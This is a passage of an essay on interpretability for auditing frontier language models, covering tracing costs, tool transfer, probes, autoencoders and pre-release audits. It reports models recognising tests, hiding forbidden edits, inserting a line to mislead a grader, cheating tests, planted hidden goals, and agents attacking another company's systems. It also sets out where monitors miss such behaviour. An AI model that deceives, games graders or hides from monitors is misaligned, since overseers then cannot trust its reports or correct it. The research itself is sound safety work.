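| One attribution graph | 1 analyst | 3 months | 3.2 hours | 3 months | the trace |
| Every neuron once | 16 chips | 1 month | 3 days | just over 1 month | the trace |
| All pairs of connected neurons | 100,000 chips | 1 month | 22 months | 23 months | retirement |
| 1,000 prompts, one token each | 1 analyst | 3 months | 21 months | 24 months | retirement |
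| 1,000 prompts, one token each | 10 analysts | 3 months | 2 months | 5 months | the trace |
| 1,000 prompts, answers of 1,000 tokens | 100 analysts | 3 months | 18 years | 18 years | retirement |

The estimate for the single-neuron sweep assumes the chips run at a tenth of full speed, while the estimate for testing all pairs assumes full speed and the reuse of saved results. At a tenth of full speed, testing the pairs would take 18 years. Even at full speed, renting the chips would cost about $3 billion for one paragraph, so the project would run out of money before the model was retired.

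For one short prompt, an attribution graph or a test of each neuron can be finished before the model is retired, but a test of every pair cannot. Tracing the thousand prompts could finish before or after retirement, because adding analysts shortens the work almost in proportion.

In the table, a prompt counts as explained after one three-hour attempt. Only about a quarter of Lindsey's prompts gave satisfying insight, and at that rate 1,000 satisfying explanations would take 12,800 hours. Ten analysts would need about eight and a half months, plus the time to build the tools, and would still finish before the median model is retired, but five analysts would not.

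Because building the tools takes months and one graph takes hours, a late start can limit a team more than a slow method. A team with finished tools and one analyst could complete about 90 graphs during Anthropic's 60 days of notice, while a team that began building when the notice arrived would complete none. Building takes three months and a typical leading model stays ahead for seven weeks, so a team that starts on release day will usually produce its first graph after the model has lost the lead.

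Retirement is not a hard deadline for the developer. Anthropic could continue testing a retired Claude model as long as it kept the parameters, and anyone with a copy of an open model could likewise continue testing that model.

### Whether tools carry over

*Nothing Lasts Forever* counts seven models in Anthropic's Opus line from May 2025 to July 2026, about one every ten weeks. If each new version needs new tools, a single team that takes three months to rebuild them would fall further behind with every release.

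Neighbouring versions may have a lot in common, though. Developers usually train a base model on a huge amount of text, then fine-tune it, or train it further, on a smaller set of examples to make it a helpful assistant. Fine-tuning leaves the design unchanged and often changes the parameters only slightly. In 2024 Kissane and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders trained on a base model still work after fine-tuning. They replaced the fine-tuned model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. The autoencoders did well on the chat versions of Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B but badly on the chat version of the first Gemma 2B. For Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues found that autoencoders trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B were nearly as accurate on the chat version as those trained on it directly.

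A tool can score well on average and still lose the features that matter most to an auditor. In a second study of the small Qwen model, Kissane and colleagues looked for the features behind its refusals of harmful requests. Dictionaries trained on general web text represented refusal less compactly and less readably than those trained on chat conversations. A tool carried over from a base model may well describe Texas and Colorado correctly but represent poorly whatever the developer added in fine-tuning.

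These studies used sparse autoencoders. Fine-tuning could do more harm to a transcoder, which also has to imitate the layer's computation. A developer could continue training the old transcoder on the new version instead of starting again. If that took a tenth of the original training text, training the smaller transcoder for the example model on 1,000 chips would take two days instead of 19. But nobody has shown that a tenth is enough for a model of this size.

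Labels for neurons may also remain accurate after fine-tuning, since neuron 500 in layer 20 is still in the same place and probably reads nearly the same direction. A developer could run the new version on the text used for the original labels, which would cost about $900 at full speed, and relabel only the neurons whose strongest examples had changed. If 5% of the 96 million poles needed new labels, one cheap pass would cost about $4,800. After training a new base model from scratch, the developer would have to label everything again, because neuron 500 in the new model has no connection to neuron 500 in the old one.

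Crosscoders compare two models directly. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced them in October 2024. A crosscoder is a dictionary trained on the activations of both models at once, for the same text. Each feature has a single activation but separate decoders for model A and model B, and the lengths of the decoders show how far the feature belongs to each:

share of B = ‖decoder B‖ / (‖decoder A‖ + ‖decoder B‖)

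If both decoders have a length of 2, the share is 0.5 and the models have the feature in common. If the length is 0.1 in model A and 1.9 in model B, the share is 0.95 and the feature seems to be new in model B. An analyst who already understands model A can start with the new features. If 2% of 30 million features were new, the analyst would have 600,000 to examine.

But the method can report differences that don't exist. Minder, Dumas and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B in 2025 and found that the original training penalty made many shared features look unique to the chat model. The penalty increases with decoder length, so training can shrink the base model's decoder for a feature to nothing even though the base model has that feature. They got more reliable results from a training rule that directly limits the number of active features. It would be worse if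 the crosscoder labelled a new feature as old, because an analyst would then skip it.

A crosscoder could in principle link a new generation of models to an older one, because the two models don't need the same number of layers or neurons. But it needs activations from both. A developer that had deleted the old model's parameters would have only the activations it had saved, so there is a practical reason to keep a model's parameters even when nobody plans to serve it again.

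### The race with capability

In his 2025 essay, Amodei describes a race between interpretability and the growing intelligence of models. He would bet strongly that within five to ten years, by 2030 to 2035, interpretability will be a reliable way to find problems even in very advanced AI. But he thinks systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, and he considers it basically unacceptable to deploy them without understanding how they work.

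His proposals were meant to speed up interpretability research and allow more time for it. He wanted companies and universities to put more people on interpretability, and Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. He also wanted export controls on chips to give democratic countries a lead of one or two years, part of which they could use for interpretability before building the most powerful systems.

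By Amodei's dates, two extra years would only move the deadline from 2027 to 2029, still before 2030. The argument therefore relies on interpretability speeding up or on partial progress being useful. Amodei says partial progress is useful because each advance makes problems easier to find, which seems right. A graph that reveals a hidden goal in one case out of four is a poor guarantee, but it can still lead to a discovery.

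In September 2026 he went further and called for slower development in an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Slower development would keep each set of tools useful for longer, though it wouldn't make an individual graph quicker to read. If a new version came every 40 weeks instead of every ten, a team that took 13 weeks to build its tools would have 27 weeks to use them before the next version arrived.

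*Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment stress-testing team at Anthropic, as writing that auditing is starting to get really hard and that the field will need new techniques, for example from interpretability, to keep up. It also describes the investigation of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents working on a benchmark attacked the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The investigators had so much evidence that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

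The usual reply to the race argument is that better AI also speeds up interpretability. Amodei mentions that AI systems already label features and that Anthropic was working on automating the search for circuits. Such help mainly reduces *r*, the reading time in the formula. Suppose a program explains all 1,000 prompts and one analyst spends 177 hours, or just over a month, checking the explanations for a random 59 of them. The project then takes a little over four months instead of 24. The model is still in service at that point, and the analyst can estimate roughly how often the explanations are wrong.

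How much this helps depends on what else gets faster. The same AI systems also write code for the next model, and if they halve both the tracing time and the time between versions, tracing still takes up the same share of the time between versions. Their help may also be least reliable where it is most needed. The agents that Khan and colleagues tested were better at proposing explanations than at testing them, and a model suspected of hiding something is a bad choice for explaining itself. An older model that people trust more could interpret the trace instead, although it might miss ideas that only the newer model has.

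Automation also can't make exhaustive tracing practical. If AI-designed software made patching ten times faster, 100,000 chips could test all the connected pairs in the example paragraph in about two months, well before the model's retirement. But testing every group of three would still be impractical, because 112 million neurons form about 37 million times as many groups of three as pairs.

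## What can be learned before a release

Before launching a model, developers read its activations at selected places to look for signs of particular problems, such as deception or a suspicion of being tested. They don't have time for a full causal trace in the weeks available. Reading activations takes much less work because it shows what information the model has at one point, without tracing where that information came from or what effect it has later. If a reading looks worrying, researchers can change the activation and see whether the model behaves differently.

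### Four ways to read an activation

A linear probe is the simplest tool. It takes in the running sum *x* at one layer and token and returns a score for a single concept. In a common version, researchers average the running sums over texts that involve the concept, subtract the average over texts that don't, and use the difference *d*:

score = *d* · *x*

Anthropic built its emotion probes for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, using invented stories in which characters feel a given emotion. The probes respond to any character in the text, so a high score for fear may reflect someone in a story rather than the assistant. Probes also detect only what somebody thought to look for. But they need very little computation, and Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert" to them because they work.

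A sparse autoencoder takes the same running sum and returns the features active in it, and nobody has to choose the concepts in advance. *White-Box Interpretability*, a page in an online guide to Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, describes one trained on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. Its features included "security bypass" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

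The Jacobian lens returns words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, designed it to find concepts that a model is ready to put into words, now or later in its answer. They calculate how a small change to the running sum at layer ℓ would shift the running sum at the last layer, and average this over many tokens and 1,000 prompts:

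*J*(ℓ) = average of ∂*x*(last layer) / ∂*x*(ℓ)

word scores = *W* · norm(*J*(ℓ) · *x*)

Here "norm" rescales the list, and *W* is the table the model uses to turn its final running sum into token scores. When Gurnee's team asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the model wrote only the numbers, but the lens showed words such as "halfway", "thoughts" and "consciousness". The basic version of the lens can show only concepts that fit in a single token, and its results for roughly the first third of the layers are mostly unreadable.

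A natural language autoencoder returns several short passages of text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a version made of two networks that start as copies of the model under study. The first receives an activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of it. The second reads only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation. Training rewards the first network when the second's reconstruction is accurate.

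After initial training on summaries written by another model, the pair recovers 30% to 40% of the variation in the activations, and further training raises this to between 60% and 80%. The descriptions don't seem to contain a secret code, since translating them into French hardly reduces the accuracy. But they often contain false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that wasn't in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred at neighbouring tokens.

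Researchers can also use the descriptions to change the model's output. For the rhyme about the carrot, the researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" throughout a description of Claude Opus 4.6's activation at the line break. They reconstructed activations from the original and edited descriptions and added the difference to the model's running sum. Opus then ended its line with "mouse" or "house", but only about half the time.

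Most of the costs below are extrapolations to the example model. They assume chips running at full speed, a sparse autoencoder with a million features, and a vocabulary of 160,000 tokens.

| Tool | Result for each activation | One-time computing | Computing for the 100-token prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | one score | under a minute | almost none |
| Sparse autoencoder | a list of active features | about 50 GPU-hours | 0.004 seconds for one layer |
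| Jacobian lens | a ranked list of words | about 64 GPU-hours | 0.04 seconds for all layers |
| Natural language autoencoder | about 500 tokens of text | about 680 GPU-hours | 8 seconds for one layer |

The last one-time figure is scaled up from a training run on Gemma 3 27B, which took a day and a half on 16 H100s. The figure is probably too low, because training on the example model would also need enough chips to hold two very large networks. Even so, it is a tiny fraction of the 450,000 GPU-hours estimated for the smaller transcoder.

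Reading the output takes longer than producing it. At 500 tokens per activation, the descriptions for one layer of the example prompt come to about 37,000 words, which take about two and a half hours to read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that describing every token becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens, so auditors have to choose which parts of a long session to read.

Developers can prepare these tools before a model is finished. Anthropic often starts its natural language autoencoders from early training snapshots. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the autoencoders seem to work on related versions of the same model, though the team hasn't studied this carefully.

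### Whether a good test result was real

When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour on its existing tests fell to zero. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) uses the case as its main example, because the result could mean either that Sonnet had become better behaved or that it had become better at recognising tests.

According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* (2025), Anthropic found that the model's representations of concepts such as "fake or suspicious content" grew stronger during training. These representations were active while the model read emails designed to tempt it into blackmail. When the researchers subtracted a pattern from the model's activations to steer it away from the idea of being tested, it wrote less often that it might be in a test, and in some scenarios it misbehaved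 more. Google DeepMind puts the rate after steering at roughly 8%. The best pattern came from a single pair of contrasting prompts and needed no sparse autoencoder.

The experiment showed that the zero was weak evidence of good behaviour, but the 8% is not an estimate of how often Sonnet would misbehave in real use. Subtracting a pattern can disturb a model in other ways, and Google DeepMind says that distinguishing these side effects from the effects of removing a suspicion is a core difficulty.

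Anthropic released the model and included the experiments in its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*. The problem more clearly affected what the company published about its next small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. In a passage Willison quotes, Anthropic explains that it left out the full results of its blackmail, murder and framing scenarios because Haiku had often written that it seemed to be in a test, and Anthropic expected that it also recognised tests without saying so.

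Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later looked for this silent recognition in Opus 4.6. For each transcript, they described the activations at 50 randomly chosen tokens and counted the transcript as "aware" if any description referred to a test. More than 5% of transcripts were aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its text. Among 50 transcripts of ordinary programming work, the method flagged two, both about designing evaluations. The measured rate rose when the researchers steered Opus towards the idea of being tested, and fell or stayed the same when they made the prompts more realistic.

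These checks make it likely that the method detects something real, but the rates are useful only for comparisons. With 50 tokens per transcript, a false alarm on one description in a thousand would flag about 5% of transcripts. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations seemed largely to distinguish tests from real use, although this had only modestly affected its behaviour so far.

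### Finding the source of a fault

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one case, Anthropic's team found references to Russian in the descriptions of the model's activations well before "vodka", the most Russian word in the prompt. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. The same pattern appeared in four other transcripts, each with a different language.

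This led the team to suspect that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in their original language. They searched for such examples and found them, without having to trace how the model turned a faint suggestion of Russian into a Russian sentence.

A second fault looked more worrying. Researchers gave Opus a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the disagreement. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the calculator and then relied on its own result. An attribution graph supported this by showing that features for numbers ending in 91 were already active while Opus processed the question.

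References to deception appeared in the descriptions only at the token where Opus gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the model noticed the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive anyone. The graph is good evidence for where 491 came from. The evidence about planning is weaker, because it depends on finding no sign of deception at earlier tokens in the one layer they read.

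Zvi wrote in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic was right to release the model but that the company's process for such decisions was breaking down.

### Signs of concealment in Mythos Preview

Anthropic already had examples of bad behaviour from Mythos Preview and wanted to know what was happening inside the model when they occurred. Huang describes cases in which early versions broke a rule and then tried to hide it, for instance by keeping forbidden edits out of a project's change history. This happened in fewer than one in 100,000 interactions. In these cases, features associated with concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active.

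Those features make an innocent accident a less likely explanation. But a feature for concealment might also be active when a model reads a detective novel, so researchers need to know whether it affected what the model did. According to the guide to the card, Anthropic used gradients to identify causally important features. These gradient-based estimates need the same checks as the estimates in attribution patching.

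Mythos Preview was told to complete a task without macros, which are short stored routines. It used one anyway and put the line "No_macro_used=True" at the top of its script. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions of the model's activations mentioned a grader that this line might mislead, but the model's written output did not mention a grader.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested a similar pattern in Opus 4.6 with a toy task. The user asked for a random odd number, but the instructions said that even numbers earned a reward. Opus nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description and steered the model with the difference between the two versions. It gave odd numbers much more often, and more often than when they steered it in a random direction. They had not edited the word "odd", so the change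 seems to have affected how the model represented the situation rather than simply promoting an answer. But the effect was fragile, and the team couldn't reproduce the original behaviour through Anthropic's public API.

When Mythos Preview kept failing a task, its desperation score on Anthropic's emotion probes rose, then dropped once it found a way to cheat the test. A developer could use a rising score to decide which sessions to inspect. *Section 4b*, another page of the guide, describes a related system that regularly sampled transcripts during training and monitored features for deception, distress and cheating.

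None of this seems to have determined the release decision. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, but *Overview*, also part of the guide, attributes that restriction to the model's ability to attack computer systems. In June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after its analyses indicated that the model was aware, while carrying out reckless actions, that they were transgressive.

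### What a clean result is worth

Nanda, as quoted by Henry, thinks interpretability is a promising way to "demonstrate misalignment, but failure to do so tells us little". In the earlier example of a method that reveals a quarter of hidden goals, a clean result barely lowered the auditor's 10% suspicion. If the same method also raised a false alarm for 4% of models without hidden goals, an alarm would raise the suspicion to 41%. The alarm wouldn't prove that the model has a hidden goal, but it would give the auditor something specific to test.

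An experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shows how a clean result can mislead. They audited a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with the same kind of hidden goal as the model that recommended chocolate for soup. Its training included an invented Oxford study listing 52 preferences that grading systems supposedly share. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of them and conceal that it was doing so. An AI agent then had to find what connected the model's odd habits.

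With a natural language autoencoder, the agent could succeed without seeing any of the training data. Some of its descriptions explicitly linked the model's behaviour to known biases in grading systems. A sparse autoencoder didn't reliably help. It had features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

The successful tool read a layer just before the middle of the model, which the researchers chose because Lindsey and colleagues had already found the relevant feature there. At a layer two thirds of the way through the model, the descriptions often mentioned individual biases but never the grading system, so an auditor who had read only that layer would have missed the underlying goal.

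An auditor of a new model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The natural language autoencoders that the team evaluated for Opus 4.6 and two Haiku models all read a layer two thirds of the way up the model, and so did the sparse autoencoder for Mythos Preview. The best layer may differ between models and concepts, but this audit is a good reason not to rely on a single layer.

The blackmail test on Opus 4.6 is a second example. The model sometimes wrote openly that it suspected a test, yet the method based on 50 tokens detected this less often than reading the text did. This is partly because of sampling. If a suspicion shows at 20 of 4,000 tokens, 50 random tokens include at least one of them only 22% of the time. But descriptions of tokens right beside the written suspicion didn't mention it either, so reading more tokens wouldn't have fully solved the problem.

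Nanda's argument holds in both cases. It would be weaker if auditors knew how often their tools miss a problem. They can estimate this by planting goals in test models and counting how many the tools find. A clean result would then be more informative, at least about goals like the planted ones. A goal that arose naturally, or that a model had learned to hide from these tools, might be harder to find.

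*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* (2026) makes a related criticism of Anthropic's reassuring conclusions. Many of the evaluators were AI models from the same family as the model under evaluation, so their agreement may reflect shared blind spots. In September 2026, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic alignment risk from very low to low in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It attributed the change to incidents during cybersecurity evaluations, so the evidence came from observed behaviour rather than from a reading of the model's internals.

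### Specific questions or complete mechanisms

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind used to aim for a complete account of how models work. In late 2025 it announced that it would instead choose concrete safety problems and judge its methods by how well they solved those problems. According to Wiblin's summary, Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead.

*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) gives disappointment with sparse autoencoders as one reason for the team's change of approach. For much of 2024 the team had measured progress by how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed activations, but it couldn't say what level of accuracy would be useful. When the researchers tried them on practical tasks, probes built from their features mostly failed to work better on unfamiliar data, though the team had expected them to. The autoencoders were still good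 at finding things nobody had thought to look for. The team now recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or using a probe, and moving to complex ones only if those fail. The paper also uses the Sonnet 4.5 audit to argue for this approach.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* treats complete reverse-engineering as one bet among several, without claiming that it is impossible or should stop, and says it should be judged by practical results. One commenter objects to that standard, arguing that nobody can predict how the most important discoveries will be used, and that Newton or Darwin could not have justified their work by its likely effects within ten years. Another replies that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements.

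In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things, because people built them and they are closed, deterministic systems. He says biologists haven't given up, so AI researchers should be just as ambitious. This fairly answers the claim that understanding is impossible, but it doesn't show that researchers will reach complete understanding in time to help with current models.

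*The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that the pursuit of practical scores will displace understanding, and gives natural language autoencoders as an example. Nobody can tell which part of an activation produced a given sentence, and the sentence may be made up. This objection holds for the tool used alone, but in the audits of Opus 4.6 the team used the descriptions to form hypotheses, which it then checked with attribution graphs, changed prompts and searches of the training data.

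The two approaches differ most in how they handle problems nobody has anticipated. A practical test requires someone to define success, most easily by planting a known problem, while a complete mechanism would also include the unknown ones. For a developer launching in a few weeks, answering specific questions is a better use of time because a complete mechanism won't be ready. The case for the complete approach is stronger for research that can continue across many models, such as Cammarata's attempt to describe whole networks.

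### Questions that need a fuller trace

A partial reading can answer a question when researchers know which concept to look for and can observe what happens when they change it. To find out whether a model blackmails less often because it recognizes that it is being tested, for example, they can suppress that recognition and measure the rate of blackmail again. They can also find the source of an unwanted habit if the reading leads them to training examples that explain it.

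Showing that a model had no hidden motive for a particular answer is much harder, because the motive could be at a layer nobody read. A full causal trace could settle this for one prompt if someone could recognise the motive in it, but showing that the model has no hidden goal at all would require understanding the whole model.

Tools that put activations into words may also miss secret triggers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a model may be unable to describe a trigger that someone has planted in it, even when a mechanistic method can detect it. A fuller trace would help only if the auditor's prompts contained the trigger. A developer who can't rule out such a trigger can still limit what the model can access and monitor it after release. Linear probes need so little computing that they can run on every conversation.
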